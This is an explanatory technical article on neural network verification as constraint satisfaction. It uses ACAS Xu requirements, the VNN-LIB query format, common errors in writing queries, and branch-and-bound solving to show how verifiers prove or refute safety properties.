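# Neural network verification as constraint satisfaction: safety requirements over sequences, counterexamples and proofs

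## What a verifier is asked and what its answers mean

Neural network verification uses proof and automated search to determine whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. It treats the network as a fixed mathematical function and reasons about a whole region of inputs at once, whereas ordinary testing checks the network's outputs on chosen inputs. The usual method is to describe a violation of the requirement as a set of constraints and give these to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them or for a proof that none exist.

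Much of the field's work has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as an example. An early design kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

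*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten requirements for these networks. One of them, φ3, covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, where "clear of conflict" would be the wrong advisory. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. For every such input, some other advisory must score lower than "clear of conflict".

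The whole subject rests on turning this requirement round. Write X for the set of allowed inputs, Y for the set of safe outputs and f for the network. The requirement is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

and its negation is

there is some x in X for which f(x) is not in Y.

Exactly one of these two statements is true, so the requirement holds precisely when the second has no solution. Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the network breaks the requirement. For φ3, an output is unsafe if the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four, which adds four inequalities on the outputs to the ranges on the inputs. Katz and colleagues checked φ3 on 42 of the networks and proved in every case that no solution exists, using just under eight hours of computing time in total.

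The function f has a simple structure. In a feedforward network, values pass through a sequence of layers and never return to an earlier one. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function σ:

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here z₀ is the input, Wᵢ is the matrix of weights and bᵢ is the vector of constants. The most common σ in verified networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, which solvers exploit.

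*Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) gives the standard definition of a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of values for them and a set of constraints, each restricting the values that some of the variables may take together. A neural network verification query is a problem of this kind. Some of its constraints restrict the network's inputs, others describe an unsafe output, and the rest encode the arithmetic of each neuron. The question is whether all of them can hold at once. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a solver that takes this approach, with an engine that checks whether a query's linear and piecewise-linear constraints are satisfiable.

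*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first verification method, for simple networks with one hidden layer, to a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski. Around 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella replaced a network's smooth activation functions with straight pieces and passed the resulting constraints to general-purpose solvers, which could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. Dedicated solvers, including Reluplex, arrived in 2017 and handled the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Researchers have compared their tools at a yearly competition since 2020. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

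### The answers a verifier can give

A query describes a failure to meet the requirement, and it has two definite answers. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that a violation exists, and UNSAT means that none does. The competition's rules likewise state that a specification defines a counterexample. Newcomers often reverse the two answers because "satisfied" sounds as if the requirement holds.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to show both answers, SAT and UNSAT, by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, and its output is y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Violating the requirement y > −5 would take inputs with |x₁ + x₂| of at least 5, but |x₁ + x₂| never exceeds 4 in this range, so the query is UNSAT. If the requirement is tightened to y > −3, the query becomes SAT, because the input x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4.

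A verifier can also stop without a definite answer. "Unknown" means that the method finished without deciding the query, and a timeout means that it reached the time limit first. Neither is evidence about the network. In 2017 Reluplex timed out on four of the 45 networks for one ACAS Xu requirement, φ1, and on the only network for another, φ7. The 2026 competition used the same networks, with different solvers and hardware. It posed the ten requirements as 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools decided all of them, 139 as UNSAT and 47 as SAT.

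How far to trust a verifier's answers depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never reports a requirement as proved when it can be violated. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) adds that any violation a complete verifier reports must be real.

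| | Verifier answers UNSAT | Verifier answers SAT or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **No violation exists** | Correct proof | Missed proof or false alarm: *completeness* rules this out |
| **A violation exists** | False proof: *soundness* rules this out | Correct if SAT; a complete verifier does not stop at unknown |

For safety, a false proof is the dangerous error, because people stop looking for a fault that is still there. A missed proof wastes time and may lead to a needless redesign. Many verifiers accept missed proofs, giving up completeness for speed. They usually compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If this set lies inside the safe region, the requirement holds. If part of it lies outside, that part may contain only outputs the network cannot produce, so the verifier should answer "unknown".

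SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, illustrates how much this loses. It first searches for a counterexample and then tries a fast incomplete proof. On the 186 ACAS Xu queries, it found 38 violations and 54 proofs and left 94 open. Comparing these counts with the totals from the three tools that decided every query shows that 85 of the 94 open requirements hold and 9 can be violated. Treating "unknown" as a sign of danger would therefore have been wrong about 90% of the time, while treating it as a sign of safety would have missed nine violations.

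Papers differ in how they use "sound". Katz and colleagues call a procedure sound only if its SAT and UNSAT answers are both correct. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only show that some false requirements are false.

### Refuting a requirement and proving it

One input that violates a requirement is enough to refute it. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it and comparing the output with the requirement, without trusting or understanding the solver that produced it. The competition's scoring relies on this. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that passes their own check.

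A proof can't be checked as quickly. The region in φ3 contains infinitely many points if its five inputs are real numbers, and far too many to enumerate even at a computer's limited precision. Before the networks existed, engineers had tested the ACAS Xu system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to prove that no faulty behaviour lies between the tested points. An UNSAT answer must cover those points too, so it has to come from reasoning about the function rather than from running it on a list of inputs.

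Falsification is the search for a counterexample without any guarantee of finding one that exists. It takes little compute and scales to large networks, and any counterexample it finds is as conclusive as one found by another method. If the search fails, it has shown neither that the requirement holds nor that it is violated. According to Bunel and colleagues, a prover must show that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

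A search can easily miss violations, as the toy network shows. Suppose the requirement is y > −3.9. Violations occur only in two small corners of the input square, which together make up 1/1,600 of its area. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 54 per cent chance of seeing no violation. An image classifier can have thousands of inputs rather than two, and its violations may occupy a far smaller share of the input space.

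A search tool that never returns UNSAT cannot issue a false proof, but it becomes unsound if it returns UNSAT because it found no violation. SobolBox, a competition entry, does this. It samples inputs, climbs from the promising ones towards the extremes of the output, and returns UNSAT if the range it has seen excludes a violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The confidence has some basis, since the tool gave 115 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu and incurred no penalty. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, however, the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers. A good record is a reason to expect that the next answer will be right, but this is weaker than a proof and should be labelled differently.

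### Single runs, closed loops and the limits of a proof

φ3 concerns a single run of a network, with five numbers in and five scores out. In flight the system runs once a second. Each advisory changes the aircraft's heading, and the new heading changes the numbers that reach the network a second later. A system in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs is a closed loop, and the requirement that matters to a pilot, that the aircraft do not collide, is a requirement on the loop.

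Meeting φ3 contributes little to that goal. The two aircraft it describes start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in under a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation. A network can satisfy φ3 on every input the property covers while two aircraft at the same altitude pass well within 500 feet of each other. Safety depends on what the system advised during the preceding minute, when there was still room to turn.

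Bak and Tran analysed the loop by working backwards from the collision states, one second at a time, to see whether any path leads back to a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They found such paths and confirmed that the original networks steer aircraft into collisions along them. So networks that pass φ3 on single runs still fail in the loop.

Bak and Tran's analysis assumes favourable conditions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A counterexample found under these assumptions is still informative, because a system that fails in ideal conditions cannot be considered safe in worse ones. A proof, however, applies only when the assumptions hold. Bak and Tran also report that, with a narrower range of speeds for the aircraft, a version of the system that rounds its measurements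 to a coarse grid is safe. This guarantee does not cover the original system, or cases where the intruder turns or the pilot hesitates.

A proof also applies only to the network that the solver worked on. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current standard language for queries. A query lists the shapes and number types of a network's inputs and outputs and the constraints on them, while the network itself stays in a separate file. Engineers can therefore verify the same file that they deploy, but if they retrain the network, even slightly, the old proof does not cover the new version. Even when the file is the same, a proof may not match the deployed network exactly, because solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic with rounding at every step. Sometimes the verified network is a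 substitute for the one used in practice. One competition benchmark concerns database indexes that in practice use a tree of several networks. Verifiers handle such trees badly, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and an UNSAT answer for that network does not directly prove anything about the tree.

A proof covers only the requirement as written, which may differ from what was intended. φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks. All 35 counterexamples were genuine, but the behaviour proved acceptable on inspection, so the fault lay in the requirement. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder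 is distant.

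## Writing a requirement on a single network run as constraints

Engineers write a verification query for one run of a ReLU network in four steps. They bound every input, write each layer's weighted sums as equations, write each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, and add the negation of the requirement. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to show every constraint:

```
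z  = x₁ − x₂
w  = 2z − 1
h₁ = ReLU(z)
h₂ = ReLU(w)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Requirement A is that y is at most 0.4, and requirement B is that y is at most 0.6. The two queries differ only in their last constraint.

| Step | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Bound the inputs | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Write the weighted sums | z = x₁ − x₂, w = 2z − 1 and y = h₁ − h₂ |
| Split the ReLU for h₁ | (z ≥ 0 and h₁ = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0) |
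| Split the ReLU for h₂ | (w ≥ 0 and h₂ = w) or (w ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0) |
| Negate the requirement | Query A: y > 0.4. Query B: y > 0.6 |

Query A is SAT. The input (0.5, 0) gives z = 0.5, w = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so y is 0.5 and requirement A fails. Query B is UNSAT, and the next section gives the proof.

The split of each ReLU is exact, so a set of values satisfies the constraints exactly when the network would compute those values. At zero both cases apply and give the same result. The method also covers the usual layers of image networks. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at many positions, so its constraints are still weighted sums. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, so it is split into one case for each value. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) gives a small query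 on a network with both kinds of layer. Two of the five inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, the other three lie between 0 and 0.5, and the unsafe condition is y₁ ≤ y₀. The input (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) is a counterexample, with y₀ = 16.2 and y₁ = 7.4. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid cannot be split into finitely many straight pieces, so solvers usually enclose them in an over-approximation.

The negation of "at most 0.4" is "more than 0.4", a strict inequality, which some tools do not accept. Agate, a new entry in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it. Engineers can write ≥ instead of >, but the query then counts an output exactly on the limit as a violation. For example, the example network meets the requirement "y is at most 0.5", yet the constraint y ≥ 0.5 has the solution (0.5, 0). This substitution can cause a false alarm but never a false proof.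 If the requirement forbids equality, writing > instead of ≥ can hide a violation on the boundary.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Many general-purpose optimisers do not accept "or" directly, but they do accept variables restricted to 0 or 1. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that replaces each ReLU with one such binary variable δ and four linear inequalities. It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input v. For h = ReLU(v), the constraints are:

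```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ v
h ≤ u·δ
h ≤ v − l·(1 − δ)
```

Each value of δ selects one of the two linear cases. If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ v. Since h ≥ v also holds, h = v, and h ≥ 0 then makes v non-negative. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0 and h ≥ v, h is 0 and v cannot be positive.

In the example, z is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. It follows that w lies between −3 and 1. The two ReLUs become:

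```
h₁ ≥ 0,   h₁ ≥ z,   h₁ ≤ δ₁,   h₁ ≤ z + (1 − δ₁)
h₂ ≥ 0,   h₂ ≥ w,   h₂ ≤ δ₂,   h₂ ≤ w + 3(1 − δ₂)
```

The input bounds, the weighted sums and the negated requirement do not change. The counterexample to requirement A is still a solution, with δ₁ = 1. Because w is exactly zero, δ₂ can be either 0 or 1.

The bounds l and u are part of the query, so an error in them can change its answer. If an engineer enters 0.3 instead of 1 as the upper bound on z, the constraint h₁ ≤ 0.3·δ₁ limits h₁ to at most 0.3. Since h₂ is never negative, y cannot exceed 0.3, and query A becomes UNSAT although requirement A is false. A bound that is too loose leaves the answer unchanged but usually makes the query slower to solve.

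### Three common requirements

An ACAS Xu rule constrains the order of the five advisory scores. The source code of CAISAR, a platform for checking networks against specifications, numbers the advisories from 0 ("clear of conflict") to 4 ("strong right"). The lowest score wins, so a violation of φ3, the rule for a close, head-on intruder, needs all four of these inequalities at once:

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄

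φ3 sets only minimum input speeds, so the engineer has to take the maximum speeds from the range the system is built to handle. Requirement φ2, that "clear of conflict" must never score worst, has the same form with the inequalities reversed.

A rule that demands a particular advisory leads to "or" instead. If the network must advise "strong right", it breaks the rule as soon as any other advisory scores as low:

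y₀ ≤ y₄ or y₁ ≤ y₄ or y₂ ≤ y₄ or y₃ ≤ y₄

Robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave its classification unchanged, also leads to "or". Suppose a network correctly assigns an image a to class c, and the highest score wins. The input constraints allow each pixel to move by at most ε:

aᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε for every pixel i

The requirement is that the score y_c exceeds every other class's score. Its negation is that y_j ≥ y_c for at least one other class j. The negation therefore has nine alternatives for a classifier with 10 classes, and 199 for the competition's Tiny ImageNet network, which has 200 classes.

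Negating a requirement swaps "and" with "or". In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the network proposes 845 bounding boxes for an image, and the requirement is that at least one of them still identifies the object after a small perturbation. Negation turns this "or" over the boxes into an "and", so a counterexample must make every box fail.

A box of pixel ranges can include images outside the changes an engineer has in mind. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns an indoor robot whose camera shifts or turns slightly. Its input constraints are the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement. These constraints allow every view the camera can have during the movement, but also combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. An UNSAT answer still covers every movement in the range, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never record.

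Some verifiers accept only constraints joined by "and". According to *Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for Vehicle, a tool that checks networks against higher-level specifications, queries in verifiers' input formats are hard to write and read, and the formats often lack "or". Without "or", an engineer can pose one query for each alternative. The requirement holds only if every query is UNSAT, so a single SAT answer refutes it.

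Another solution is to move the "or" into the network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, do this for the condition "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". They add two neurons, t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a third that computes their sum. The sum is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds, but it is zero when the scores tie, so this construction misses violations if ties count as unsafe. Bunel and colleagues use a maximum instead, and the constraint max(y₂ − y₁, y₂ − y₃) ≥ 0 includes ties.

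Monotonicity is the requirement that raising a certain input never lowers the output. The competition includes it for networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return, since a broader query should not have a lower estimate. One run cannot violate monotonicity, because a violation is a comparison between two runs. The query therefore contains two copies of the network with the same weights and separate variables. To check that the example network's output never falls as x₁ rises, the engineer writes the constraints for both copies, marks the second copy's variables with a prime, and adds:

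x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′ and y > y′

This query is SAT. The inputs (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) satisfy it, because the output falls from 0.5 to 0 as x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.

### The VNN-LIB format

Engineers rarely write out a network's equations by hand, because the solver reads the weighted sums and ReLUs from the network's own file, usually in a common format called ONNX. The VNN-LIB file, which holds the rest of the query, needs only the input bounds and the negated requirement, so it describes a counterexample. In version 2.0, query A looks like this after an opening line that gives the version number:

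```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.4))
```

The comparison sign comes before the two quantities it compares, and numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x₁. A solution must satisfy every "assert" line.

Version 1.0 contained only assertions. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues point out that it had no precise grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. They also point out that it assumed one network with one input array and one output array, so monotonicity could not be stated directly. People who needed two copies of a network merged them into a single ONNX file, but a solver given the merged file could not reuse what it had deduced about one copy for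 the other.

Several competition benchmarks show how designers worked around these limits. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The requirement is that the network's output y stays close to a simpler linear model of it:

A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U

A and b define the linear model, and L and U are the permitted errors. The limits on y depend on the input x. The designers, citing a limitation of VNN-LIB, added a connection that carries the inputs to the output and a layer that computes the linear model there.

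The ml4acopf benchmark tests networks that predict settings for a power grid. A prediction must not violate the grid's physical and operating constraints by more than a set tolerance. Calculating the size of a violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers added a component to each network that calculates it. The network files for cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems, also include the controller and the equations of the controlled system. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) already describes both benchmarks in this form, for an edition held before VNN-LIB 2.0 appeared.

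These additions make the queries possible, but they also move part of the requirement out of the VNN-LIB file, where a reviewer would look for it. An error in an added layer changes the requirement even if the VNN-LIB file is correct. The solver also works on a network file that differs from the deployed one, so someone has to check that the original network inside it is unchanged.

Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. It has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of the problem that each file poses. A query can now involve several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and values inside a network's hidden layers. For monotonicity, the engineer declares the same network twice:

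```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The full file also bounds the four inputs. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same ONNX file and lets the solver share deductions between the copies. The similar keyword "isomorphic-to" links two networks that have the same structure but different weights. It is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining, where a violation is an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a set amount.

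Version 2.0 also requires engineers to declare the type of number in a query. The type "float32" means the 32-bit arithmetic that many deployed networks use. The type "real", used in the files above, explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. An UNSAT answer to a "real" query may therefore be wrong for the deployed network, but anyone who reads the file can see that its author accepted this risk.

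Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that versions 1.0 and 2.0 offer the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no grammar, so what an engineer could write depended on what each solver accepted, which may explain the disagreement. In version 2.0, an assertion can combine inputs and outputs, so the LinearizeNN requirement fits in the query file. The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf still needs its extra component.

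The competition adopted the new version within months. In the 2026 edition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions. Four in the second track came only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. The tools could read most of the new files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

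### Errors in writing a query

If a query misstates the requirement, the solver correctly answers the wrong question. Version 2.0's type checker rejects some mistakes, such as an index beyond the end of an array or a fraction where the file declares whole numbers. It can't detect the errors below, because a file containing them is still well-formed.

The simplest mistake is to write the requirement itself instead of its negation. For requirement A, the last constraint becomes y ≤ 0.4, and the query is SAT because the input (0, 0) gives y = 0. Running the network on this supposed counterexample reveals the mistake, because the output meets the requirement. The mistake is more dangerous when the network violates the requirement on every input. Suppose the requirement is y > 0.6. An engineer who doesn't negate it writes query B, which is UNSAT. This result looks like a proof that the requirement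 holds, although every input violates it.

Swapping "and" with "or" can also produce a wrong UNSAT answer or a false counterexample. If a robustness query joins the alternatives with "and", a counterexample must make every other class score at least as high as the correct one. An image that the network confuses with only one other class no longer counts, so the query may be UNSAT even though the network misclassifies that image. If the query for φ3 uses "or", "clear of conflict" only has to score as low as one other advisory, and the solver reports inputs on which the network correctly advises a turn. Checking such a counterexample against the requirement in words exposes the error. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to check, so the engineer has to test the output constraints separately, for instance by confirming that a made-up set of clearly unsafe scores satisfies them.

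A related mistake in robustness queries is to include the correct class c among the alternatives. The condition y_c ≥ y_c is always true, so every input in the range, including the original image, becomes a counterexample.

Contradictory input constraints make any requirement appear proved. If someone swaps the two distance limits in φ3, the constraints require a distance of at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500. No input satisfies both, so the query is UNSAT regardless of the network and the output constraint. To detect this, the engineer can delete the output constraint and run the query again. The answer should be SAT, since any permitted input is then a solution. If it is UNSAT, the input constraints exclude every input.

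This check misses input ranges that are nonempty but far too small. The relative heading in φ3 runs from 3.10 radians to π, about 3.14. If the engineer rounds the upper limit to 3.1, only one heading remains. The query without its output constraint is still SAT, but an UNSAT answer to the full query covers almost none of the intended cases. Comparing the width of each range with the requirement can also reveal this error.

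Scaling errors are harder to see because the numbers in the file look reasonable. Engineers usually rescale inputs before training so that quantities with different units have similar ranges, and the query must use the same scale. Suppose a network was trained on distances divided by 60,760 feet, the system's maximum range. The 1,500 to 1,800 feet in φ3 then become about 0.0247 to 0.0296. An engineer who enters 1,500 and 1,800 without rescaling them is asking about an intruder at least 17,000 miles away. The result, whether SAT or UNSAT, then has no bearing on φ3.

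Two competition benchmarks show how easily an image query could use the wrong pixel scale. One uses a perturbation of 1/255, which is a single brightness level if pixels run from 0 to 1. The other, on traffic signs, uses perturbations from 1 to 15, which make sense only if pixels run from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-255 scale, a perturbation of 1/255 changes almost nothing, so the requirement is very likely to hold. On the 0-to-1 scale, a perturbation of 1 allows every possible image, so a counterexample is almost certain. To test for a scaling error, the engineer can fix the query's inputs to an example whose output is known from training and check that the network gives the same output.

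## Solving the constraints: bounds, case splits and cost

Without its ReLUs, a verification query would be easy to solve. The input bounds and weighted sums are linear constraints, and linear programming, the standard way to optimise a linear quantity under such constraints, can handle many thousands of them. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, since it is either active and returns its input or inactive and returns zero. A network with n ReLUs therefore has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

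Solvers can finish because they don't need to check most combinations. If a ReLU's input cannot change sign anywhere in the allowed region, only one of its cases applies, so n is just the number of undecided ReLUs. Some of the remaining combinations are impossible because their cases contradict each other. Reluplex made 52,080 case splits to decide requirement φ3 on 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. For φ1, which concerns a distant, slow intruder, it needed about 37,000 per network on the 41 networks where it finished.

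### Why no known method is fast on every query

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. This problem is in NP because checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

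The proof shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true, 0 for false and 1 − c for "not c". A single ReLU then evaluates the clause:

```
s = a + b + (1 − c)
t = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)
```

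If all three parts are false, s and t are both 0. If at least one is true, s is 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0, and t is 1. The network adds up the t values of all n clauses, and the query's output constraint is that this sum is at least n, so a solution must make every clause true.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a query's input bounds also allow every value in between. Setting every variable to 0.5 would make s equal to 1.5 in every clause, so every formula would appear satisfiable. To exclude such values, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. Between 0 and 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be at most 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. The construction that Katz and colleagues print for this step also allows 0.5, but replacing it with this one repairs the proof.

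The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable. Four tools decided all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution to each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't tell us how hard it will be to verify the networks people train in practice.

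### Three attempts to prove requirement B

Requirement B is that the output of the two-input example network is at most 0.6. The network computes h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(2z − 1) and y = h₁ − h₂, where z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the requirement. The bound is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for h₁ and h₂ both depending on z. h₁ reaches 1 only when z is 1, and then h₂ is also 1.

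A linear relaxation keeps this connection. It replaces an undecided ReLU, whose input v lies between l and u, with three inequalities that enclose its bent graph in a triangle:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ v
h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)
```

For h₁ the last inequality becomes h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. For h₂ the useful ones are the first two, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 2z − 1. Together they give

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − max(0, 2z − 1)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.75 at z = 0.5. This improves on 1 but still exceeds 0.6. At that point the relaxation has h₁ = 0.75, while the real ReLU returns 0.5.

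Splitting on the sign of z removes this error. If z ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and 2z − 1 is negative, so h₂ = 0 and y = 0. If z ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly z, and y ≤ z − max(0, 2z − 1), which has a maximum of 0.5 at z = 0.5. The two cases cover every input and neither allows an output above 0.6, so query B is UNSAT.

One split was enough, even though the second of the network's two ReLUs stayed relaxed. Better bounds and more splits can partly replace each other. With interval arithmetic alone, the case z ≥ 0 would still have given a bound of 1.

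### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers automate this combination of bounding and splitting, a procedure known as branch and bound:

1. Start a list of open subproblems that contains only the original query.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an over-approximation of its outputs.
3. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe output, discard the subproblem.
4. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input from the subproblem. If the output is unsafe, stop and answer SAT.
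5. If it is safe, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list. The split either makes an undecided ReLU active in one part and inactive in the other, or cuts the range of one input in half.
6. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, answer UNSAT.

A SAT answer thus comes from running the network, not from a bound. In the example, the relaxation of the whole query is worst at z = 0.5, so the verifier might try the input (0.5, 0), which gives an output of 0.5. This violates requirement A, whose limit is 0.4, so the verifier can answer SAT without splitting. The output does not violate requirement B, so for B the verifier has to split.

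Many tools search for a counterexample before they compute bounds. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an input slightly to bring the output closer to a violation, and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

Splitting on ReLUs always ends, because once every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed case, all the constraints are linear and linear programming decides the subproblem exactly. Halving input ranges, however, may never end. The example network meets the requirement "y is at most 0.5" with no margin, since y equals 0.5 wherever z equals 0.5. On any box of inputs around such a point, however small, interval arithmetic gives a bound slightly above 0.5, so the splitting never finishes.

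Halving input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs produces 32 boxes, but halving all 3,072 input ranges for a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

The choice of which ReLU to split on also matters, because fixing the phase of one can determine the phases of many others. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined the phases of the rest.

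### How the main solvers differ

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated bounds one at a time. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged. The solver searches for an input in that range that gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0. The solver raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the output of one ReLU to match, then that ReLU's input and the network's input, and finally lowers the other ReLU's input to −0.5. These values satisfy every constraint, so the solver finishes without a case split.

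Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. For example, if the eighth nested split exposes a conflict that the fifth created, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together. Its successor, Marabou, also accepts other piecewise-linear functions. This approach suits networks with a few hundred ReLUs and queries with many linear constraints, but its many small repairs make it slow on large networks. Neither solver was among the ranked tools in the 2025 or 2026 competition.

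Mixed-integer programming uses the encoding with one binary variable δ per ReLU. A general-purpose optimiser first lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation, and then splits on δ where necessary. The optimiser's speed depends heavily on the bounds l and u in the encoding. In the example, the relaxation gives y ≤ 0.75 with the correct bounds on z, but only y ≤ 500.25 if an engineer enters −1,000 and 1,000 instead.

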